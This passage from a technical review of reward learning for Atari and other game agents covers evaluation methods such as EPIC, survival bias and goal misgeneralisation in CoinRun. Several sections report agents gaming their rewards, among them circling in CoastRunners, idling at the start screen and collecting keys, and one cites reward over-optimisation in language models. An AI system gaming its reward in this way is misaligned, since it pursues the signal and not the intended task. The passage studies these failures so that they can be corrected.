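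The remedy with the best record is to collect new labels on the agent's own behaviour, as Ibarz and colleagues recommend. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 synthetic drawer labels on trajectories that the planner had produced. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504, and 975 with the cautious ensemble, about as much as with 2,000 labels on the original data. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) raises the reward where an ensemble disagrees, so that the agent visits those situations and people can label them. Rewarding disagreement instead of penalising it makes sense only while someone is still labelling.

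In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to add to a handwritten reward. In each round, they train an agent on the current reward and collect labels that compare its behaviour with that of a mediocre but safe policy. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, their method needed far fewer labels than learning a reward from scratch. In CoastRunners, a few comparisons between circling the lagoon and ordinary racing might be enough to correct the reward.

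Adding new labels during training doesn't always help. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added labelled trajectories from the latest agent in each of 50 rounds. The learned reward remained accurate on test pairs, but the agent trained on it still performed poorly. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each further round helps less.

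## How do learned rewards compare with the game's own score?

Researchers can check a learned reward against the game's score by training an agent on the learned reward and counting the agent's points, comparing the two rewards directly, or looking at which parts of the screen the reward network responds to. These checks can disagree. In Q*bert, T-REX's reward tracked the game's score poorly, but the agent trained on it still scored high.

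### Points scored by the agent

Most studies report the agent's performance on the game's own score. The table compares T-REX's results on four games with those of agents trained on that score and those of the professional tester who recorded demonstrations for Ibarz and colleagues.

| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | Agent on T-REX's reward | Agent on the true score | Professional tester |
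|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Agents trained on the true score did better in every game except Q*bert, where T-REX's agent lured Coily off the board. But the reward isn't the only difference between the two sets of agents. The T-REX agents trained with PPO for 50 million frames and had no demonstrations to copy, and their results are the best of three runs. The true-score agents used Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, so they also learned from the tester's recordings.

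An agent's score depends heavily on the training algorithm. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained agents on the true score with PPO for 10 million steps, and these averaged 360 in Breakout and 1,746 in Seaquest. Two agents trained on Seaquest's true score therefore differ in performance by a factor of seven, so most of the gap in the last row of the table probably has little to do with T-REX's reward.

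Michaud and colleagues also fitted a network directly to the true reward, using an expert's play, and trained PPO agents on the network's output for the same number of steps. Those agents averaged 142 in Breakout and 712 in Seaquest, about 40% of the averages for agents trained on the true score. Approximating the reward with a network apparently lowered scores even when the network didn't have to infer a player's aims. The exact percentage is unreliable, though, because the agents trained on the true reward fell to 259 and 934 when the researchers removed the score display from the screen, although their reward hadn't changed. Either the agents had been using the display or results vary a lot between runs.

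Ibarz and colleagues compared agents trained on the true score with agents trained on a learned reward in nine games, using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations for both. The agents trained on the true score did better in seven games. The gap was largest in Seaquest (12,400 against 500) and smaller in Beamrider (5,170 against 4,100). The agents trained on the learned reward did better in Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500). Private Eye's score changes very rarely, so a learned reward that changes more often may be easier to learn from. The researchers warn that the comparison is unequal, because an agent that saw the true score only as often as their annotator gave feedback would do very poorly.

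Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the agent's score can also mislead about the quality of the learned reward. A good reward looks bad if the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise it, which may have happened to T-REX in Montezuma's Revenge. A bad reward that ranks the best route first but swaps the second-best and the worst can look good, because the agent gets the top score until a later level closes the best route.

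### Correlating returns

Another check takes less computation because it requires no training. It consists of adding up the learned and true rewards over each game in a recorded set, then calculating the correlation between the totals. Ibarz and colleagues did a version of this by plotting the learned reward against the true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the learned reward were perfect, all the points would fall on a straight line.

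How closely the learned reward matched the score depended on the length of play compared. In Q*bert, the reward learned from the contractors' labels didn't reflect whether the agent had covered one tile or two within 25 steps, but it matched the score well over 1,000 steps. In Enduro, the network fitted its training labels badly, with a loss more than four times the lowest possible value. The game gives points continuously according to speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point, and the network's reward didn't capture such differences. The network did learn to penalize crashes, and its reward matched the score well enough for the agent to drive well.

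The correlation between a learned reward and the game's score also depends on the recordings. In a set that mixes short, bad games with long, good ones, any reward that is positive at every step, even a constant one, will correlate with the score.

Shaping causes a further problem because it shifts each game's return by an amount that depends on where the game started. If the starting positions vary, the correlation can fall even though the two rewards are equivalent. Gleave and colleagues tested a small task in which an agent moves along a line towards the middle, and found a return correlation of about 0.37 between a simple reward and its shaped version. This matters less in Atari games, which start from nearly the same screen each time.

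### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure that ignores shaping, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first adjusts each reward function:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, independently of each other. If someone adds a potential Φ to the reward, R(s, a, s′) drops by Φ(s), but −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The term with s′ cancels the rest of the shaping in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of moves, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

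EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

For a small worked case, shrink Catcher to two positions, "under" the block and "away" from it, with a block that never lands. There are four possible moves, all equally likely, and no discounting. The second reward below is the first one with shaping added, using a potential of 2 for "under" and 0 for "away":

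| Move | +1 for being under | Same, with shaping | +1 for arriving under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away → away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Away → under | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Under → away | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Under → under | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without any adjustment, the first reward has a correlation of 0.83 with the second and 0.58 with the third. To adjust the second reward's value of 3, EPIC adds the average reward for a random move from "under" (−0.5), then subtracts the average from "away" (1.5) and the overall average (0.5), which gives 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The four adjusted values are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for both the first and second rewards, so their distance is 0. For the third reward they are −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, which have zero correlation with the first reward's values, so the distance is 0.71. EPIC is right to separate these two rewards, because an agent maximizing the first would stay under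 the block, while one maximizing the third would keep leaving so that it could arrive again.

The first reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, as does T-REX's, whose reward network receives only the current observation. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that EPIC's adjustment only subtracts a constant from such rewards, so the EPIC distance can be calculated directly from the correlation of the raw rewards.

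EPIC can also find differences between rewards that an agent's score doesn't reveal. In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, two rewards on a small grid lead to the same best route past a cliff, as long as every move works as intended. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 because they penalise falling differently. If the ground is slippery, only one of them makes a detour worthwhile.

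The researchers proved that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward:

loss in true return ≤ 16 × K × (typical size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how badly the coverage distribution represents the moves that the best policies make, and its best possible value is 1. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 16 times the typical reward per step, which is a useful guarantee when a game's return is hundreds of times that reward. In a game with millions of possible screens, K could be so large that the limit on the loss is too high to be useful.

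In practice, the distance did predict how well agents trained. The main test was a maze in which the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The distances below use random play as the coverage distribution, and a return closer to zero is better:

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return of a new agent |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Fitted directly to reward values | 0.04 | −5.5 |
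| Fitted to preference labels | 0.07 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, reward based on the state | 0.57 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, reward based on state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 |

The agents trained alongside the two AIRL discriminators did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. The discriminators' rewards were adequate for the moves those agents made but nearly useless for training a new agent from scratch. The learned reward behind Tucker and colleagues' good Catcher result may have the same weakness.

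EPIC compares rewards only on the moves someone chooses to test. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the true one everywhere except near a distant spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. With random play as the coverage distribution, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.02, lower than any learned reward's in the table. With expert play, it was almost zero. But an agent trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4. Mixing random and expert play raised the distance to 0.40, because the expert moves took the agent round the wall and the random moves then took it off the expert's path.

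Testing too much carries the opposite risk. The EPIC formula uses random draws that can pair states that could never follow each other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. In an Atari game, the draws might include a jump from the first screen to the last. A network that takes both screens as input has not been trained on such a jump, so its output could distort the distance. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on grids and simulated bodies, not on game screens.

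### Looking inside the reward network

All of these comparisons need the true reward. Michaud and colleagues used three techniques that don't need it to look for problems in learned rewards. They calculated how much the learned reward changes when each pixel changes slightly, blurred patches of the screen to see which ones altered the reward, and made artificial screens to test their guesses.

The researchers started with a small grid where the agent gets +1 for reaching a goal in one of two corners. They trained a network to predict the true reward from the images before and after each move. To do this correctly, the network should find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. But its output hardly depended on the first image. The researchers guessed that it was giving 1 when no goal was visible in the second image and 0 otherwise, which works because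 the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They confirmed this with artificial images. The network gave a reward close to 1 when the goal was deleted and about 0 when a second goal was added, even if the agent had reached one of them.

Despite this apparent fault, new agents trained on the network's reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The values had all changed, but reaching a goal was still worth slightly more than anything else. Michaud and colleagues say the reward would fail in a world with an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it.

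The network reacted mostly to the ball in Breakout, but most consistently to the score display in Seaquest. This is because Seaquest updates the display in the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect a change in the digits, while Breakout updates it one step later. Hiding the display left Breakout's predictions unchanged and made Seaquest's much noisier. This supports T-REX's practice of blacking out the score and is a reason for caution about any Atari study that leaves the score visible to the reward network.

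Brown and colleagues made similar maps for D-REX with the score hidden. Among the Seaquest screens they checked, the one with the lowest reward came one frame before a shark hit the submarine, so the network had learned to recognise danger before the game imposed any penalty. In Pong, where D-REX's agent did badly, the network responded to the ball and paddles but also to marks outside the playing field. In Q*bert, it responded to the stairs in a way the researchers found hard to interpret.

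Such maps are useful for finding possible errors in a learned reward. They are much less useful for predicting what an agent will do, because they don't distinguish changes in the reward that affect the best policy from changes that don't. For example, doubling all the rewards is a large change that leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the values of the best and second-best states is a small change that can alter it completely.

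### Points for staying alive

A high game score is weaker evidence that a learned reward matches the player's intention if a much simpler reward would also have produced that score. The simplest candidate is a reward for not losing.

GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and it is still 0.69 per step once the agent matches the expert (D = 0.5). At that rate, the total reward is 69 for a game of 100 steps and 139 for a game of 200 steps. The agent gets no reward after the game ends, so it can raise its return by making the game last longer. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias. Using log D instead causes the opposite problem, termination bias. The reward at D = 0.5 is then −0.69 per step, so the agent gains by ending the game quickly.

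Survival bias helps in a game like Breakout, where losing the ball ends the game sooner. It hurts when the task is to finish something, because the agent loses its income by finishing. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces both biases to the implicit reward of zero after the end and proposes learning that reward as well. The game formally continues in an extra "finished" state, and the discriminator compares the expert's time there with the agent's. As *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) sets it out, the return from the final step becomes

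reward for the final step + (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) × learned reward for the finished state

With γ = 0.99, the sum in brackets is 99. If the finished state also gives a reward of 0.69, the agent receives about 69 in total for finishing, exactly as much as for playing forever at 0.69 per step, so the bias disappears. But a single finished state doesn't distinguish completing a level from dying in it, so the fix doesn't help when a game can end in several ways.

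Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem differently. They hid the ends of games from the agent, so it experienced one continuous game. In every game except Pong, the synthetic annotator treated an ending as a penalty. The agent then had to learn from the labels that dying is bad.

T-REX's and D-REX's rewards also pay for every extra step. Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters by training agents on a constant reward of +1 per step, with the same set-up as for D-REX. T-REX's agents trained in much the same way, so their scores are roughly comparable:

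| Game | +1 per step | D-REX | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,584 | 7,220 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 69 | 95 | 221 |
| Enduro | 0 | 248 | 587 |
| Pong | −5.3 | −9.5 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 17,074 | 22,544 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 1 | 801 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 624 | 1,123 | 1,033 |

Agents trained on the constant reward, which contains no information about the player, beat D-REX's best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. Beating the demonstrator in those games therefore doesn't show that a method has learned anything from the demonstrations. T-REX's Beam Rider agent scored 2.5 times its best demonstration, but less than an agent rewarded only for surviving.

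Enduro and Seaquest provide much better evidence. An agent can make either game last indefinitely by doing nothing, so the constant reward is useless there, but both learned rewards produced agents that play. In Breakout, T-REX's agent also scored three times as much as the agent trained on the constant reward.

D-REX needed extra training data to achieve these results. Without it, the learned reward function often gave agents a small reward just for staying alive, and some stayed at the start screen collecting it. Brown and colleagues therefore added four recordings of doing nothing to each game's data and ranked them last. This builds in the assumption that idling is bad, which is true of most games but didn't come from the demonstrations.

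### Points for seeing something new

An agent can also score well by looking for novelty. In many Atari games, new screens appear only after the player has destroyed something or reached the next level, so seeking new screens often raises the score too.

*Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (2020) introduced a method called GIRIL. It trains a network to predict the next screen, using a short recording of an expert that ends when the expert loses the first life. The network then stays fixed, and the agent earns more reward when the prediction is wrong, so the recording mainly determines what counts as familiar. GIRIL's agents beat the expert in all six games in the study.

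Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, built on GIRIL with a method called Imitation Learning with Double Exploration (ILDE). Its reward has three parts:

reward = imitation reward + λ × prediction error + exploration bonus

The imitation reward comes from a discriminator with the information bottleneck described earlier. The prediction error is GIRIL's, and λ sets its weight. The exploration bonus is larger for screens unlike the others the agent has recently seen. The expert was a PPO agent trained on the true score, and the learner received only the first tenth or so of a one-life recording's worth of data. Zhao and colleagues trained ten agents per game on six Atari games and also tried leaving parts of the reward out:

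| Parts of the reward | Average score (expert = 1) | Games above the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and exploration bonus | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation and prediction error | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Prediction error only (GIRIL) | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Prediction error and exploration bonus | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three (ILDE) | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Novelty-seeking accounted for most of the agents' score. Agents trained with only the two novelty terms averaged 4.71 times the expert's score, while those trained with only the imitation reward averaged 0.37 times. Adding imitation to the two novelty terms raised the average to 5.33, but adding it to the prediction error alone lowered the average from 4.87 to 3.50. In Beam Rider, the full method scored the same with and without the imitation reward (11,453), and in Krull it scored less with it. Results also varied widely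 between runs. In Q*bert, the full method averaged 70,566 with a standard deviation of 75,310. Imitation may have helped in BattleZone and StarGunner, though scores varied widely there too.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE assumes a task in which seeking novelty helps, and that its results may mean it "does not (only) extrapolate the intention in the partial demonstration". Their results on simulated robots fit that explanation. On a walking task, for example, ILDE scored 998 and GIRIL 997, so the large gains in games didn't carry over to a task where novelty is less useful.

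All six versions use the recording in some way, so the study can't show how much even the novelty terms depend on the expert. The constant-reward agents from the D-REX study used no demonstrations, so they give a rough idea for the two games that both studies used. They scored 2.9 times as much as Zhao and colleagues' expert in Beam Rider and 2.7 times as much in Q*bert.

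## Do learned rewards carry over to new levels and games?

An agent can use a learned reward in three kinds of new setting. A new level keeps the game's rules but rearranges its walls, enemies and prizes. A change of rules, or dynamics, alters what the buttons do or how things move, like the slower paddle in Catcher. A different game may have almost nothing in common with the original. T-REX's agents beat their demonstrators in the same game they were trained on, so their scores don't measure how well a reward carries over to any of these settings.

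The fair test of a learned reward is to train an agent on it in the new setting and measure the agent's true score. Many studies instead test an already trained policy there without further training. If that policy does badly, the reward may still be right.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't memorise a route. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right, next to the end wall.

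Demonstrations from such levels can't show whether the player wants the coin or wants to go right. The two candidate rewards give different returns only when the coin moves:

| What the player does | +1 for touching the coin | +1 for reaching the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to the end, where the coin is | 1 | 1 |
| Stops at a coin halfway along | 1 | 0 |
| Runs past a coin halfway along | 0 | 1 |

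Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the standard levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents learned from the true reward (10 for the coin and 0 for everything else), not from demonstrations or a learned reward. They still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

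The fault was therefore in the policy, since the reward was still correct. An agent that kept training on that reward in the new levels would earn nothing for running past the coin. An agent with a learned "go right" reward would be worse off, because it would still be rewarded for reaching the end wall, and further training would make it better at getting there.

A reward network might well make this mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, which uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the return still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to them. A critic isn't quite a reward network, because it predicts future reward, but this one had learned from the true reward on the same screens. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agents walked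 through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of it. Apparently, the policy had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the moved coin 59.1% of the time. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it 55.5% of the time, so the agent probably got most of its coins by accident.

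The script's result also lets us estimate roughly how many demonstrations a learner needs to choose between the two rewards in the table. Suppose the learner looks only at whether the player got the coin. When the coin has been moved, a player who wants the coin always gets it, and one who wants to go right gets it 55.5% of the time. Each demonstration in which the player gets a moved coin therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the coin reward by 1/0.555 ≈ 1.8, and ten of them raise even odds to about 360 to 1. Demonstrations with the coin at the end don't change the odds, however many there are, because both players always get it.

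Experiments with the true reward also suggest that a little variety in the coin's position helps a lot in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find the coin anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. But in a maze game where the prize was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before agents stopped relying on its usual location.

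The misleading clue may be something other than position, so moving the prize isn't always enough either. In another of their games, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests. Recordings from the original levels would show a player who seems to value keys.

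Armstrong and colleagues addressed the ambiguity in the reward itself. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compares rewarded and unrewarded situations from training with images from 50 new levels in which it receives no reward, and produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. A person looks at one typical image for each and picks the correct function. After a further 100,000 steps of training on the chosen reward in the new levels, the agent got the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 65.4% for an agent trained on the average of the two candidates, with no human choice. This is a modest result for such a simple game, but it shows that one human choice can help if the algorithm has already found the right alternatives.

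### Superhuman agents on easier games

Atari agents trained on the right reward can also fail when the game changes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made variants of Atari games by altering the console's memory while a game was running. Most are easier than the original games. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variant stops all the cars.

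The clearest example is Pong. The computer's paddle normally follows the ball, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work found that agents rely on the paddle's position as a shortcut. In the "lazy enemy" variant, the computer's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This shouldn't make the ball harder to return, but it makes the shortcut useless, and agents do worse.

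The researchers tested several standard algorithms on about 30 variants of 17 games. The agents had trained on each game's own reward for 200 million frames. Average performance fell considerably for every algorithm. IMPALA, the most robust, still scored above the human reference on average. But its performance fell by more than half on ten of the 15 variants that the researchers also gave to people.

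About 130 people, not selected for gaming skill, practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variant for another 15. They scored higher on 13 of the 15 variants than on the originals, usually by a lot. They scored slightly lower on the Bank Heist variant, which added police cars, and more clearly lower on the Ms Pac-Man variant, which changed the maze.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers picked these 15 variants because most agents did badly on them and they expected people not to. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the variant, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. But the results show that an agent can get a superhuman score in the original game with a policy that depends on accidental features of that game. An agent trained on a learned reward could show the same drop when its policy is moved to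 a new level, even if the reward is perfect.

### Why a reward on states may survive a change of rules

Suppose an agent does get to practise under the new rules. Whether the old reward is any use then depends partly on what it takes into account. Fu and colleagues explain this with a three-state example, which is easy to turn into a game. The player stands in a hall. Pressing left leads to a treasure room and pressing right leads to a trap, and from either one the player goes back to the hall. Two possible rewards are:

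| Situation and action | Reward based on the state | Reward based on state and action |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, press left | 0 | +1 |
| Hall, press right | 0 | −1 |
| Treasure room, go back | +1 | 0 |
| Trap, go back | −1 | 0 |

With no discounting, the best player under either reward always presses left and earns +1 per round trip. The two rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1 for the treasure room, −1 for the trap and 0 for the hall, so it is impossible to tell them apart from recordings of perfect play.

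If the doors switch places, so that left leads to the trap, an agent that trains on the state-based reward learns to press right. An agent that trains on the action-based reward keeps pressing left, because that reward has the old door layout built into it, and over 50 round trips its true return is −50 instead of +50.

Fu and colleagues make AIRL's reward term g depend only on the state so that it can carry over to different dynamics. They prove that such a reward works under any dynamics if three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, the learned reward must lead to the same play as the true one in the original game, and all the game's states must be linked, directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

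The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same predicted play can differ only by shaping:

learned reward(s) = true reward(s) + γ × (average of f at the next state) − f(s)

Here f is an unknown function of the state. Neither reward depends on the action, so the average of f at the next state can't depend on the action either. In a game without randomness, f must then have the same value in every state the player can reach from s in one step. In the hall, the treasure room and the trap must have the same f, which rules out the potential that caused the problem. The links extend this equality to the whole game, so f is constant and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant.

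This tiny game fails the linking condition because the player alternates between the hall and a room, so no state leads to both the hall and a room. If we added 5 to the hall's reward and subtracted 5 from each room's, the changes would cancel over every round trip and the play would stay the same. But if a new version let the player stand still, an agent trained on this reward would stay in the hall and collect 5 per step. If the demonstrator's version had already allowed standing still, all three states would have been linked, and the recordings would have ruled out this reward.

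Randomness weakens the argument, because two averages of f can be equal even when the values of f differ. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in some games that satisfy the linking condition, AIRL still can't recover the reward up to a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example that helps show how this can happen. One of two rooms is worth +1, and the player lands in the other room 75% of the time whichever button they press. Since the buttons make no difference, the expert plays the same way whether the first room is worth +1 or −1.

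Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then add an expert from a second version of the game, in which the buttons matter very slightly. A learner that knew exactly how both experts play could work out the reward. In practice it has a limited number of recordings, and a reward with the wrong sign fits them almost as well as the true one. In a third version, where the player can choose to stay in the good room, an agent trained on the wrong reward would leave that room whenever it could. The researchers prove that two experts are enough for the reward to transfer to any dynamics if their versions of the game differ enough, and that one expert is enough for small changes in the dynamics.

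Without restrictions of this kind, there is no general guarantee that a learned reward will carry over. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for a wide class of assumptions about the demonstrator, even if the dynamics differ in only one state. It finds the same problem when the discount factor changes. Suppose the recordings fit a reward with shaping for γ = 0.9, and someone trains an agent on it with γ = 0.99. The shaping terms no longer cancel, and each visit to a state with a potential of 10 adds a penalty of (0.99 − 0.9) × 10 = 0.9. Recordings don't show the player's discount factor, so a learner could easily assume the wrong one.

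Fu and colleagues' experiments match their theorem. On small random problems with 16 states, the state-based version of AIRL recovered the true reward, and a new agent played optimally after the dynamics changed. With the action-based version, the new agent did only slightly better than random. When the researchers moved the gap in a maze wall from one side to the other, only the state-based reward consistently got new agents to the goal. They also trained a four-legged robot to run and then disabled two of its legs. An agent retrained on the state-based reward learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 for the true reward and −59 for a GAIL policy without retraining.

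However, AIRL's state-based reward was nearly useless to a new agent in the maze that Gleave and colleagues used to test their distance measure. Leaving actions out of the reward can also make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, Fu and colleagues' state-based version scored 892, while their action-based version scored 1,840.

Another way to get a reward that transfers is to vary the dynamics during the demonstrations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, using rewards that could depend on both state and action. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the researchers then measured the largest loss of true return across 1,000 new dynamics. The table gives this loss multiplied by 100, so lower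 is better:

| Method | Ten dynamics, all about equally different | Ten dynamics, some similar and some unusual |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses the dynamics | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, takes the ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, one dynamics only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one dynamics only | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When all the demonstrations came from a single set of dynamics, the learned reward transferred worse than plain behavioral cloning. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because they would leave the same parts of the reward undetermined. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) did much better with demonstrations from ten different dynamics that varied about equally from one another. When the differences were less even, using the dynamics in turn was hardly better than cloning, but letting the learner request the most informative ones helped.

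Villin and colleagues also tried 100 small mazes with three possible goals. A learner that chose its mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took them in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which the player couldn't reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no square it could reach was worth more than another. All these problems are small enough to solve exactly, and the researchers leave larger ones to later work.

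### Twenty levels of a dungeon game

Procedurally generated levels provide variety, but they create a different problem for adversarial methods. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) describes a game whose levels have 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies. The expert has played three levels, one with 3 objects and 4 enemies, one with 5 objects and 1 enemy, and one with 7 objects and 2 enemies. If the agent then plays a level with 1 object and 4 enemies, the discriminator can distinguish it from the expert by those numbers alone, regardless of how the agent plays.

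Their solution was to restrict the agent to the demonstrator's levels while the reward is being learned. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a small number of random "seed" levels.
2. Record one expert demonstration on each.
3. Run state-based AIRL with the agent playing only these levels, so that the layout can't give it away.
4. Freeze the reward and train a new agent on it, with fresh random levels every time.

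They also borrowed several precautions from earlier work, including rescaling the reward and collecting more agent play, as Tucker and colleagues had done. Every episode lasted a fixed number of steps, which rules out survival and termination bias. For the new agent, they used a reward from an earlier point in training because the final one might have overfitted.

The tests used MiniGrid and DeepCrawl, a dungeon game on a 10 × 10 grid. In MiniGrid, the agent had to go through two or three rooms to find a goal tile. The three DeepCrawl tasks were to collect red potions but no other items, reach a goal in a maze, and hit an enemy using only ranged attacks. PPO agents trained on the true reward provided the demonstrations.

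In MiniGrid, 40 demonstrations were enough for the new agent to play almost as well as the expert on new levels. With 30, the original agent did well on the seed levels, but the learned reward didn't work on other levels. Ordinary AIRL, which let the agent play any level from the start, failed with 100 demonstrations and needed 1,000. In DeepCrawl, 20 demonstrations were enough for the potions and the maze, and 10 were enough for the ranged attacks. Ordinary AIRL again failed with 100, and on the ranged attacks it failed even with 1,000.

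The table shows average true returns on random levels:

| Task | Seed levels | New agent on the learned reward | GAIL policy, same seed levels | GAIL policy, 100 seed levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid rooms | 40 | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| Potions | 20 | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
| Maze | 20 | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
| Ranged attack | 20 | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The gap between the new agent and GAIL reflects their training as well as the quality of the rewards. The new agent practised on the full range of levels, while GAIL's policy had played only the seed levels. That extra practice is still a real advantage of learning a reward, because GAIL leaves no usable reward to practise with. AIRL's shaping term h was also important, since agents did worse without it even on the seed levels.

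This is probably the best evidence that a reward learned from a few demonstrations can work on new levels of a game, but the conditions were favourable. The demonstrators were consistent, the network received a grid of symbols instead of a picture, and the new levels came from the same generator as the seed levels. If the generator had always put the goal in the same corner, as CoinRun does with its coin, more seed levels wouldn't have helped. Nobody can know in advance how many levels are enough, and the difference between 30 and 40 in MiniGrid shows that the number matters.

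### A reward from other games, robots and sofas

To transfer to a different game, a reward must rely on a feature that both games share. *Rank-Then-Act* (July 2026) uses the order of events in a video. In its first stage, a vision-language model receives 15 frames from an expert's video. The earliest frame stays in place, and the others are shuffled. The model describes each shuffled frame and guesses its position in the original order. Without the shuffling, it could simply answer that later frames show more progress.

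The model's training reward is Spearman's rank correlation between the guessed order and the true one. If there are no ties, this is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of frames. Suppose five frames have the true order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model guesses 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Two frames are off by one place, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A completely reversed guess would give −1.

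In the second stage, the researchers freeze the model, now called the scorer, and an agent starts playing. Every 15 steps, the scorer receives the agent's last 15 frames, shuffled in the same way, and predicts their original order. The agent's reward is the correlation between the predicted order and the true order, averaged over two shuffles. The agent receives no reward at other steps, and none from the game. Its reward is high if its recent play looks like a sequence with a clear direction, and around zero if it wanders back and forth.

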